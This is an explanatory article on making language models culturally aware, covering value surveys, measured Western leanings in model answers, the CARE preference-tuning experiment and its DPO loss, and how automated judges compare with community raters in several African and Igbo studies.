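# Training language models on community-written answers: cultural awareness, disagreement within communities, and who decides

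## What does it mean for a language model to be culturally aware?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in most of the world now ask them everyday questions about work, health, family and manners. Good answers to many of these questions differ from place to place. A culturally aware model can draw on a community's facts, practices and values to give answers that suit that community's setting, without necessarily endorsing the values. Cultural alignment is a narrower idea that is easier to measure. It is how closely a model's answers match those that members of a community give, usually to a survey.

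When a prompt doesn't specify a setting, models tend to answer from a Western standpoint. One remedy is to train the model on answers written by members of a community, or on their judgments of model-written answers. The answers they write are called community-written responses, and anyone who writes, rates or checks answers for this purpose is called a contributor.

### Where a community's answers enter training

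Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they use a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal settings so that it predicts the next word better. Most of the information a model can provide about the world comes from this stage. People in Western, English-speaking countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Preference tuning usually follows. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers use these judgments, called preference data, to make the model more likely to produce the preferred answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

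During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate community-written answers. Preference tuning uses a community's ratings of answers instead. The CARE dataset, a 2025 collection of questions and rated answers on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, is used for preference tuning.

Ordinary data for these later stages contains little about culture. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. In their sample of pretraining text, 65% of items had some cultural content, compared with 12% in a fine-tuning collection, 18% in a preference collection and under 1% in a collection of reasoning problems. The share was much higher in two datasets that drew on contributors from many countries. It was 68% in Aya, a fine-tuning dataset, and 50% in PRISM, which holds people's conversations with models and their ratings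 of the replies. These shares are rough because the labels cover whole documents in pretraining but only the prompts in later stages, the pretraining sample over-represents languages other than English, and human checkers often disagreed about what counted as cultural. A fairer comparison would probably still show some drop, because mathematics, code and science make up so much of the later collections.

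### Four senses of "culture"

Researchers use "culture" to mean several different things, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to test models, by what counts as culture in each.

Culture as knowledge means facts, traditions and symbols that someone can recall. One example is a prompt in Aya about why the festival of Baisakh Purnima matters and why people visit Lumbini, which a good reference book could answer. Culture as preference means shared moral, social or political attitudes, usually as recorded in surveys. Sahu and colleagues give the example of a PRISM user who hated the result of the Brexit referendum and asked the model for its opinion.

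Social practice, which AlKhamissi and colleagues call dynamics, is culture as people perform it with one another, for a particular audience and occasion. A shy traveller who wants to know how to approach strangers in the United States needs help with practice, and a list of national holidays would not provide it. Finally, culture as bias concerns the stereotypes in a model's output. In one test item, two people, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh, are at a courthouse for a hearing, and the question is which of them abstains from drugs. The story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks a name may well be drawing on a stereotype.

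Most prominent benchmarks test knowledge or preference. Surveys are attractive because they allow comparison across many populations and models at once. It is not always clear which category a benchmark belongs to. AlKhamissi and colleagues classify NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, under preference, while Sahu and colleagues, who use the same scheme, classify it under dynamics.

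### Knowing a view, adapting to it and endorsing it

A language model can describe a community's view accurately, give advice that works for someone living among people who hold it, or present the view as right. Cultural awareness requires only the first two. But training on a community's answers can also lead a model to present the community's views as right, even if nobody decided that it should.

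A model with knowledge of a culture does not always adapt its answers to that culture. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) reports that models with a strong command of cultural facts still had difficulty using them to write respectful answers. For this reason, *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tests knowledge of taboos separately from its use in realistic exchanges. It also tests for the opposite fault, over-sensitivity whenever a taboo comes up.

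Suppose a user in Lagos asks a language model how to decline a relative's wedding invitation, without mentioning culture. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, a proposal from Google Research (Dev, Prabhakaran et al., 2026), divides the model's task into steps. The model has to detect that the answer depends on the setting ("cultural sensing") and then work out whose setting it is ("cultural scoping"). Knowing the city helps only so much with the second step, because Lagos is home to Yoruba, Igbo and many other families, Christian and Muslim, and some of them would treat the matter much as a family in London would. When the cues don't settle the question, Dev and colleagues want the model to acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default. A sensible reply might therefore include a draft message and a question about the family.

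The reply depends partly on facts, such as whether the invitation covers one ceremony or several, whether the hosts have asked guests to buy anything in advance, and whether absent relatives in this family usually send a gift. Someone who knows the family could mark answers to these questions right or wrong.

Other parts are etiquette, such as whether to phone or write, whether to tell the couple or an older relative first, and how much of a reason to give. Some choices are better than others, and a member of the community would probably notice a clumsy one at once, but the best choice depends on who is refusing whom. Other questions are value judgements, such as how much a person owes a cousin, whether a work commitment is excuse enough, and whether a kind but untrue excuse is acceptable. Two sisters from the same household could disagree about all of these. The reply would be biased if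 it treated the relatives as overbearing because they were Nigerian.

Suppose most people around this user expect relatives to attend the wedding. Knowledge of this expectation lets a model report that some of the family may take absence as a slight. Adapting to it means suggesting an early phone call, a warm explanation and a visit after the wedding. Endorsing it means telling the user to go. Telling the user that they owe nobody an explanation would also take a side, because it endorses individual choice over family duty. A user who followed that advice might offend people whose goodwill they wanted to keep.

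### The World Values Survey and its map

Researchers often use the World Values Survey to compare models with people on values. Its network of social scientists has surveyed national samples in almost 100 countries, in repeated waves since 1981. Most recent work uses the wave that ran from 2017 to 2022, which had 259 questions on subjects such as religion, politics, work and trust.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of this material into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists answers that mark the ends of the axes. People at the traditional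 end say God is very important in their lives, put obedience and faith above independence, and say abortion is never justifiable. People at the survival end put security before self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, are cautious about trusting others, would not sign a petition, and say homosexuality is never justifiable.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores behind many answers, turns ten indicators into two scores for each respondent. A country's position on the two axes is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. The axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten indicators.

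A point on the map is thus a national average, and a particular Egyptian may be far from Egypt's point. The map also deals almost entirely with culture as preference, so a model could match Nigeria's point exactly and still fail to word a refusal to an aunt appropriately for Nigeria.

### The lean towards the United States

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, an early test using the survey, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) paired Egyptian respondents with Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 descriptions, or personas, for each country. They told four models to answer 30 survey questions as each persona, in English and in Arabic, and compared the replies with the real respondents' answers. An exact match earned full credit. On questions with graded options, a near miss earned partial credit. For example,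 a reply one step off on a four-point scale scored two thirds. They left out cases in which the paired Egyptian and American had given the same answer, since these could not show whether a model distinguished the two countries.

The average score across models and languages was 59.07 out of 100 for the Americans and 47.16 for the Egyptians. All four models scored higher on the Americans' answers. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, did better on the Egyptian answers when prompted in Arabic, but its score rose only from 47.08 to 50.15. The models also matched people of higher social class and education more closely.

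One comparison in the study suggests that more training may not fix the problem. AceGPT is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English text. Llama 2 scored 46.31 on the Egyptians and 63.10 on the Americans, while AceGPT scored 47.82 and 52.83. The gap was much smaller for AceGPT, mostly because it was worse at predicting Americans.

These models are now old, but newer ones lean the same way. Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map in 2024 and found all of them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did the same with twelve models, including several from Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its self-expression half. The exact positions are less reliable. Changing the tone of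 the prompt, but not the questions, moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. Accuracy also varies by country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model predicted Czech and American respondents far more accurately than Libyan, Indian or Nigerian ones.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (December 2025) tested which of six countries a model most resembles when the prompt names none. They used a different instrument, a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which yields six scores for traits such as deference to superiors, individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. They told each of eight models to answer as an average person and ran the survey 50 times, with randomness set to its maximum to imitate a varied population. For each country, they added up the absolute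 differences between the model's six scores and the country's real ones, so a total of zero would be a perfect match. They then repeated the test, telling the models to answer as an average person from a named country.

| Model | Distance from the United States, no country named | Nearest of the six countries | Total distance from all six, no country named | Total distance, each country named in turn |
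|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1 | United States | 1,037.0 | 792.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | United States | 1,173.8 | 1,005.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | United States | 1,214.7 | 1,049.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 107.8 | United States | 1,014.6 | 978.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114.2 | United States | 1,010.7 | 896.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 181.3 | Iran (67.6) | 699.0 | 962.0 |
| Mistral Large | 192.1 | Japan (179.3) | 1,234.2 | 931.3 |
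| GPT-4 | 195.2 | Iran (88.5) | 710.5 | 668.4 |

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its V3 model was 313.9 points from China, the largest distance in the whole test when the prompt named no country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found a strong match with the United States in four of six models, including both DeepSeek models. The exceptions in the table are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were close to Iran, India and France at once, which suggests middling answers on most scales more than an affinity with Iran. "Closest to the United States" also means closest among the six countries tested, which did not include Britain or Australia.

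Naming a country in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it worked unevenly. The total distance fell for seven models and rose by more than a third for Llama 3.1. Summed over the eight models, the distance from India fell from 1,276 to 991, and the distances from Japan, China and the United States also fell. The distance from Iran rose slightly, and the distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489. Every model instructed to answer as an average French person was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States rose from 52.1 to 98.3 when it was prompted to be American.

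How the prompt mentions the country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. In one version, the user said which country they were from. In another, the prompt told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and in a third, it asked how someone from that country would answer. The third version tests what a model knows about a country, while the first comes closer to testing whether it adapts.

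GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 away from the human respondents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model for a prediction reduced the distance by 0.073, asking it to role-play reduced it by 0.031, and having the user state their own origin reduced it by only 0.007. The three wordings ranked in the same order for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The distance fell most on religion, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the researchers compared a single reply with the whole spread of human answers, and no single reply can match a population that disagrees. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the models should have moved further when the user named their country but did not ask for its opinions.

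## How are a community's answers turned into training, and what did the main experiment find?

The effect of naming a country in the prompt varies from model to model. Training changes the model itself, so that a user in Osaka or Cairo doesn't have to ask for a local answer. The main experiment of this kind is *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025). Native speakers rated answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and the researchers used the ratings to tune several small models that anyone can download. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest models with published sizes now have more than a trillion.

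### From a question to a training pair

Guo and colleagues took some of the questions from existing datasets, keeping those that depend on culture. Native speakers wrote others, taking ideas from posts about "culture shock", in which people describe what surprised them in an unfamiliar place. Such posts are a sensible source because people seldom notice their own customs until an outsider reacts to them. But they probably also skew the questions towards what visitors find odd and away from what visitors never see.

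The questions fall into five categories: cultural entities (such as dishes and festivals), cultural commonsense (what most locals take for granted), social norms, opinions, and literacy (such as sayings and literature). CARE therefore covers more of culture than the value surveys, which treat it only as preference.

Nine language models answered the questions, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10. The CARE dataset has 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses. Most of its text is therefore machine-written, and the community contributed mainly the questions and ratings. Each rating is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a low mark was for a factual mistake, a rude tone or a dull answer. It also reflects one person's judgement, which may not be typical of the community.

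For each question, the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers form a training pair. Suppose the question is what to take to a colleague in hospital in Osaka. One answer recommends a potted plant because it lasts longer than cut flowers. Another warns that many Japanese people avoid potted plants for the sick, since the word for taking root sounds like a word for being confined to bed. A rater might give the first answer a 3 and the second a 9. Using the extremes makes the difference within a pair as clear as possible, but with nine answers to a question, the other seven go unused.

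Guo and colleagues left controversial topics out of CARE. A scale from 1 to 10 works best when most members of a community would recognise the same answer as good, and raters could score the same answer very differently on a contested question. A model tuned on CARE may have improved on gifts, greetings and proverbs, but the results don't show how it handles questions that divide Egyptians or Japanese among themselves. CARE includes less controversial value judgements, since opinions are one of its five categories.

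The researchers tested the models on 150 questions for each culture. A language model scored the answers on the same 10-point scale, and the next section discusses whether this scoring is reliable. The account geyang627 posted the public release as *CARE* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It contains 28,100 rows of data, the 450 test questions and several tuned models. The tuned models have separate versions for Chinese and Arabic, whereas a company serving users everywhere would probably want one model.

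### Direct preference optimisation

Guo and colleagues studied several methods of preference tuning. The main one is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for an earlier two-step procedure. In the earlier procedure, developers first train a separate "reward model" to predict raters' judgements. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much.

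DPO and the usual form of the earlier procedure share an assumption about raters, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3.

There is a known solution to the problem of earning high scores while staying near the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ in terms of the trained model:

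$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term depends on how much likelier the answer $y$ has become since training began. The second contains a sum over every possible answer, $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to estimate. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. For one pair, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

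$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$. It changes as training adjusts the parameters, $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.
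- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer. Each is $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that answer, which is positive if the answer has become likelier since training began and negative if it has become less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that developers choose, often 0.1. It controls how far the model may move from the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

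The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

Before training on the hospital question, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the answer that warns about potted plants and −3 for the answer that recommends one. The warning is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the recommendation about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.622$, or 0.474.

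| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Loss | Weight of the pair in the next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

The last column shows how strongly each pair affects the model during training. The effect is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, as in the bottom row. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

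The second and third rows have the same loss, although in the third the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. DPO widens the gap between two answers, and a model can do this mostly by making the rejected answer less likely. The probability then goes to other answers, which may never have been rated.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 would reduce the loss to 0.079, so further training on that pair could lower it only slightly.

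The formula doesn't include how strongly the raters preferred one answer to the other. A pair rated 9 and 2 has the same loss as a pair rated 9 and 8, which is one reason to build pairs from the highest- and lowest-rated answers. The formula also doesn't include who gave the ratings, which matters for disagreement within communities.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a simpler loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the example answer $y$ word for word. It doesn't use a rejected answer or a frozen copy of the model.

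### What the ratings changed

On the Chinese test, the score of Llama-3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, rose from 3.78 to about 4.89 out of 10. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 7.28 to 7.61. The score of Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, hardly changed.

Llama's gain is large, but the tuned Llama still scored well below the Qwen model that had received no cultural tuning. The gain closed only about a third of the gap between the two models' starting scores. Training on native speakers' ratings fell far short of making up for whatever Qwen had learned about China in its earlier training.

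Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with stronger cultural performance benefit more from this tuning, which would widen the gap between models from regions with rich cultural data and other models. The three Chinese results support this conclusion only weakly. Llama started far behind Qwen but gained more than three times as many points. It also closed a larger share of its distance from a perfect 10, about 18% compared with Qwen's 12%. Mistral did not improve, which fits the conclusion better.

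Guo and colleagues compared CARE with larger sets of generic preference data to test whether any preference tuning might raise a judge's scores on cultural questions by making answers more helpful in general. The native speakers' ratings in CARE produced the bigger improvement even though there were fewer of them, so at least part of the gain seems to come from their cultural content.

Mixing native questions, which concern the contributors' own culture, with questions about foreign cultures also helped. This is a guess, but the reason may be that the contrast teaches a model to identify which culture a question is about, while training on one culture alone might only teach it to give that culture's answer every time. That skill would help the user in Lagos whose prompt never mentions a setting.

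In the Japanese comparison, models with additional pretraining on Japanese text scored 1 to 3 points higher, while preference tuning on ratings added only 0.2 to 0.4. Pretraining costs far more and needs far more text, so a small community could afford ratings long before pretraining. Ratings seem to help most when a model already has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it well.

In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, a second team (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) later used CARE's ratings to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, a model adapted for Arabic. They tested the trained models on etiquette in the 22 countries of the Arab League. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy. With DPO, the average of the three scores rose for every model in both test languages, by 0.44 to 0.61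 points in English but only 0.13 to 0.17 in Arabic.

Liang and colleagues also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers individually marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. With CARE's ratings, KTO improved all three models less than DPO did, and it made Jais slightly worse in English.

Training on pairs can also teach a model a single custom. *Taarof* is a Persian form of ritual politeness in which, for example, a guest is expected to decline an offer before accepting it. *We Politely Insist* (2025) describes a test with 450 short scenarios, 345 of them for training. The researchers had GPT-4 generate suitable and unsuitable replies, then filtered these by hand to get 532 labelled examples. In scenarios that called for taarof, Llama 3 8B behaved appropriately 39% of the time before training and 68% after DPO. That gain is much larger than any in CARE, but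 the target is far narrower, and a model that became more deferential everywhere would score well on these scenarios.

### Imitating answers or learning from ratings

Guo and colleagues also trained models to imitate the written answers. This supervised fine-tuning helped little and sometimes made the models worse. Qwen's score on Chinese culture fell from 7.29 to 5.40, a loss more than five times its gain from training on ratings.

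In CARE, training a model on a community's judgements of answers helped more than training it to copy answers written by members of the same community, even though machines had written most of the judged answers. This is the study's most important result for anyone planning to collect community-written responses. Ratings also usually take less effort to collect. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to compare answers than to produce expert examples.

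The contrast does not hold everywhere. Liang and colleagues built a dataset, ArabPref, from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn this material into 15,530 training pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour, each in English and Arabic. Forty annotators checked the test data. The researchers combined ArabPref with CARE and compared DPO with imitation. They also tested imitation of PALM, a set of Arabic instructions and answers that native speakers curated. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

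| Model and test language | Untuned | Imitating PALM | DPO on CARE | DPO on ArabPref and CARE | Imitating ArabPref and CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 3.40 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 3.15 | 3.58 | 3.30 | 3.69 | 3.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 3.69 | 4.29 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 3.98 | 3.52 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.57 |
| Jais, English | 3.74 | 3.49 | 4.18 | 4.60 | 4.62 |
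| Jais, Arabic | 3.54 | 3.47 | 3.71 | 4.34 | 4.43 |

On the combined data, imitation matched or beat DPO for all three models in English and for Jais in Arabic. It did worse than DPO for Llama in Arabic, and it left Qwen worse in Arabic than before tuning. Qwen also got worse in Arabic when trained to imitate PALM, so the damage that Guo and colleagues saw on Chinese is not an isolated case. The two studies are not directly comparable, because a stronger model worded ArabPref's preferred answers, and a model trained to imitate them is copying that model's fluent prose.

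Nobody has established why imitation hurt Qwen so badly, but the example answers may have been worse than what Qwen would have written unaided. Imitating worse answers makes a model worse, but a model can still learn from a pair of weak answers if one is better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this idea outside the cultural setting. It tuned models with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one came from an even smaller model. Training on these pairs improved the larger models, although imitating the weak answers made them worse. The paper also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model.

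The table partly fits this explanation. In Arabic, Qwen was the best of the three models before tuning and got worse with imitation, while Llama was the weakest and improved with both sets of examples. But Jais got slightly worse in Arabic from imitating PALM and a good deal better from imitating the other set, so the quality of the examples must matter as well as the strength of the model.

The rejected answers may also be useful for training, because a sensible but foreign suggestion, such as the potted plant, is the sort of reply a model tends to give by default. DPO directly makes such replies less likely, while supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate better ones. DPO also uses the frozen copy to limit drift, and basic supervised fine-tuning has nothing comparable.

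Narrow training data could be another cause. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B better at applying their knowledge of taboos, though the gains were smaller in Spanish than in English and Chinese. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on trap questions, which test whether a model respects a taboo in a realistic exchange, its accuracy fell from 0.756 to 0.690 because it had begun to react to sensitive words regardless of context. A model trained to copy a few thousand answers on one culture could develop a similar problem.

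Finally, some of the loss may have little to do with culture. People who write answers for a dataset may write briefly and plainly, and a model that copies them may score lower if the judge favors long, polished replies. Qwen's Arabic scores offer some support for this. After it was trained to imitate answers from ArabPref and CARE, its score for cultural appropriateness rose slightly, from 3.89 to 3.94, and its score for general quality also rose. But its literacy score fell from 3.98 to 2.60, which lowered the average. CARE's single score out of 10 can't show whether something similar happened in Chinese.

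These explanations could all be true. To tell them apart, researchers would need an experiment in which the same contributors write some answers and rate others, with answer length and quality held constant.

### Larger and newer models

The models that Guo and colleagues tuned were small even by the standards of 2024, when they were current. Larger models without any cultural tuning already scored above 8 out of 10 on the CARE questions, higher than Qwen2.5-7B scored after tuning. A developer who only wanted good answers about China or Japan could have done better by choosing a larger model. Small models are still useful in some cases, for instance when a community wants to run one on its own computers.

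Liang and colleagues found the same thing with more recent models. On their test of Arab etiquette, the untuned DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 4.71 out of 5 in English and 4.77 in Arabic. Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 4.76 and 4.66, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.92 and 4.58. The best averages for any tuned small model were 4.62 in English and 4.47 in Arabic. The larger models' scores leave so little room for improvement that the test can't show whether native speakers' ratings would help them too.

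Models have more room to improve on harder questions. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 167 native speakers to write 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. The writers used nicknames, local jargon and indirect descriptions so that a single web search would not be enough to solve the riddles. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), the Germans' name for 9 November, and a solver has to realise that Germans write the day before the month. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4% of the riddles, GPT-5.5 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 66.0%.

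A local person would not get all the riddles right either. In a survey of the writers, only a third thought their riddles relied mostly on well-known facts, and 26% said theirs depended mainly on regional or local knowledge. Each riddle had to make sense to a native speaker other than its author, but not to every member of the community.

The averages hide very large differences between communities. The eight easiest included Japanese, American English and the French of France. The eight hardest, on which even Gemini averaged only 43%, included Sudanese Arabic, Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, and Mongondow, from Indonesia. No model solved more than 22% of the riddles in Lumasaba or Mongondow. The Sudanese result suggests that models can do well on Arab culture in general and still know little about one Arab country. A dataset with a single "Arab" category would probably miss this. Language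 was only part of the difficulty. When Nguyen and colleagues translated riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, the gap between those communities and ones with widely used languages shrank by only about a fifth.

CARE covers cultures with a large written record, and its results come from models that had already been trained on some of that record. Communities such as Lumasaba speakers have the most to gain from better training, but a model may have learned little about their culture that a few thousand ratings could bring out. Adapting a model to a region may not solve this problem either. Nguyen and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 27B with a version adapted for Southeast Asia. The adapted version's accuracy on riddles was 5.5 percentage points higher overall, but its gain on Southeast Asian riddles was not significantly larger than on riddles from elsewhere.

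## How can anyone tell whether a model has become more culturally aware?

Most of the gains described so far are in scores given by another language model. Such a score can rise because a model knows more about Japan, but also because its answers are more fluent or suit the tastes of the few people who built the test. Researchers mostly use four measures: multiple-choice questions, comparison with survey answers, automated judges (often given a reference answer), and the judgement of community members.

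### Recognising an answer and explaining it

Multiple-choice tests are cheap and easy to mark, but a model can pass them by ruling out the implausible options. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* Working with native speakers of Igbo, a language spoken by roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria, they prepared 296 questions on kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. Each question came in two forms, one with four options and one that asked for an explanation in two to four sentences. Eight models answered in English and in Igbo, and a linguist who is a native Igbo speaker marked their explanations for 59 of the questions.

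On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model explained more than 4.5% of the answers correctly. For most models, cultural accuracy was about as poor in English as in Igbo, so translation was not the main problem.

The wrong options may have made the first task too easy. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources through the extended family before the nuclear family. In the wrong option meant to detect a Western default, resources "must be strictly divided into equal individual portions" for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard an Igbo proverb might reject that for its tone alone. The format also could not show whether models knew regional differences, because the correct option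 was the same for Imo and Ebonyi, two Igbo states. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points when the researchers told models to answer as a person from one state or the other.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only one person marked the explanations, and another might have been more generous. That person also gave each answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness, so the two scales in effect measured one thing. The models were old by October 2026, and newer ones would probably explain more.

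### When a model does the marking

An automated judge can mark thousands of open answers in an afternoon, but it can be unreliable on cultural accuracy. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' explanations and compared its marks with the linguist's. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.83 for the quality of the language but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini was far too lenient. Gemini had explained only about a quarter of these questions correctly itself, so it may well have marked many answers without a correct one to compare them with.

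Developers can give the judge a reference answer to mark against. This helps with facts, such as which food belongs to which festival. It works less well for etiquette, because the judge may mark down a good reply that isn't in the reference. On questions of values, using a single reference means treating one view as correct.

Reward models, which score answers during training, have a related weakness. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could pick the best of four answers to questions about ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, and questions about values were the hardest. Most of the models' scores depended more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the relevant cultural content. A language model trained on such scores could learn to mention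 a culture more often without learning much about it.

### What community members notice

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with people in five African communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa, and Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. Seven language models wrote 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes, each in four illustrated parts. The stories were in Portuguese for Mozambique and English for the other communities.

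Ochieng and colleagues recruited 19 people with lived experience of these communities, called culture representatives. After a week of practice, each representative read about 40 stories set in their own community. They marked the words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong and gave each story a score from 0 to 100. They then discussed their reasons in 15 focus groups. The representatives approved 86% of the details they marked in the text but only 74% of those in the pictures. From the discussions, the researchers identified eight ways a story can go wrong.

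| Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Substitution | A detail from another community replaces the right one. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, turned up in Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa stories. |
| Hallucination | The model invents a practice or meaning. One story presented *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as food. |
| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no real connection to the story, such as a lone Kikuyu name among details from elsewhere. |
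| Norm violation | A character breaks a rule of respect, for instance by wearing a hat to a hospital appointment in Mozambique. |
| Register conflation | The language is fluent but belongs elsewhere, such as Brazilian-sounding Portuguese in Mozambique. |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | The picture and the text point to different settings, people or practices. |
| Stereotyping | The story or picture reduces the community to a few stock images. |
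| Omission | Nothing is wrong, but nothing is local either. |

A fact-checker could catch a dance presented as food, but missing local details are much harder to catch because a bland story contains no false statement. A Xhosa participant said of one such story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" it. A multiple-choice test can't detect this fault at all, because the test itself supplies the local details.

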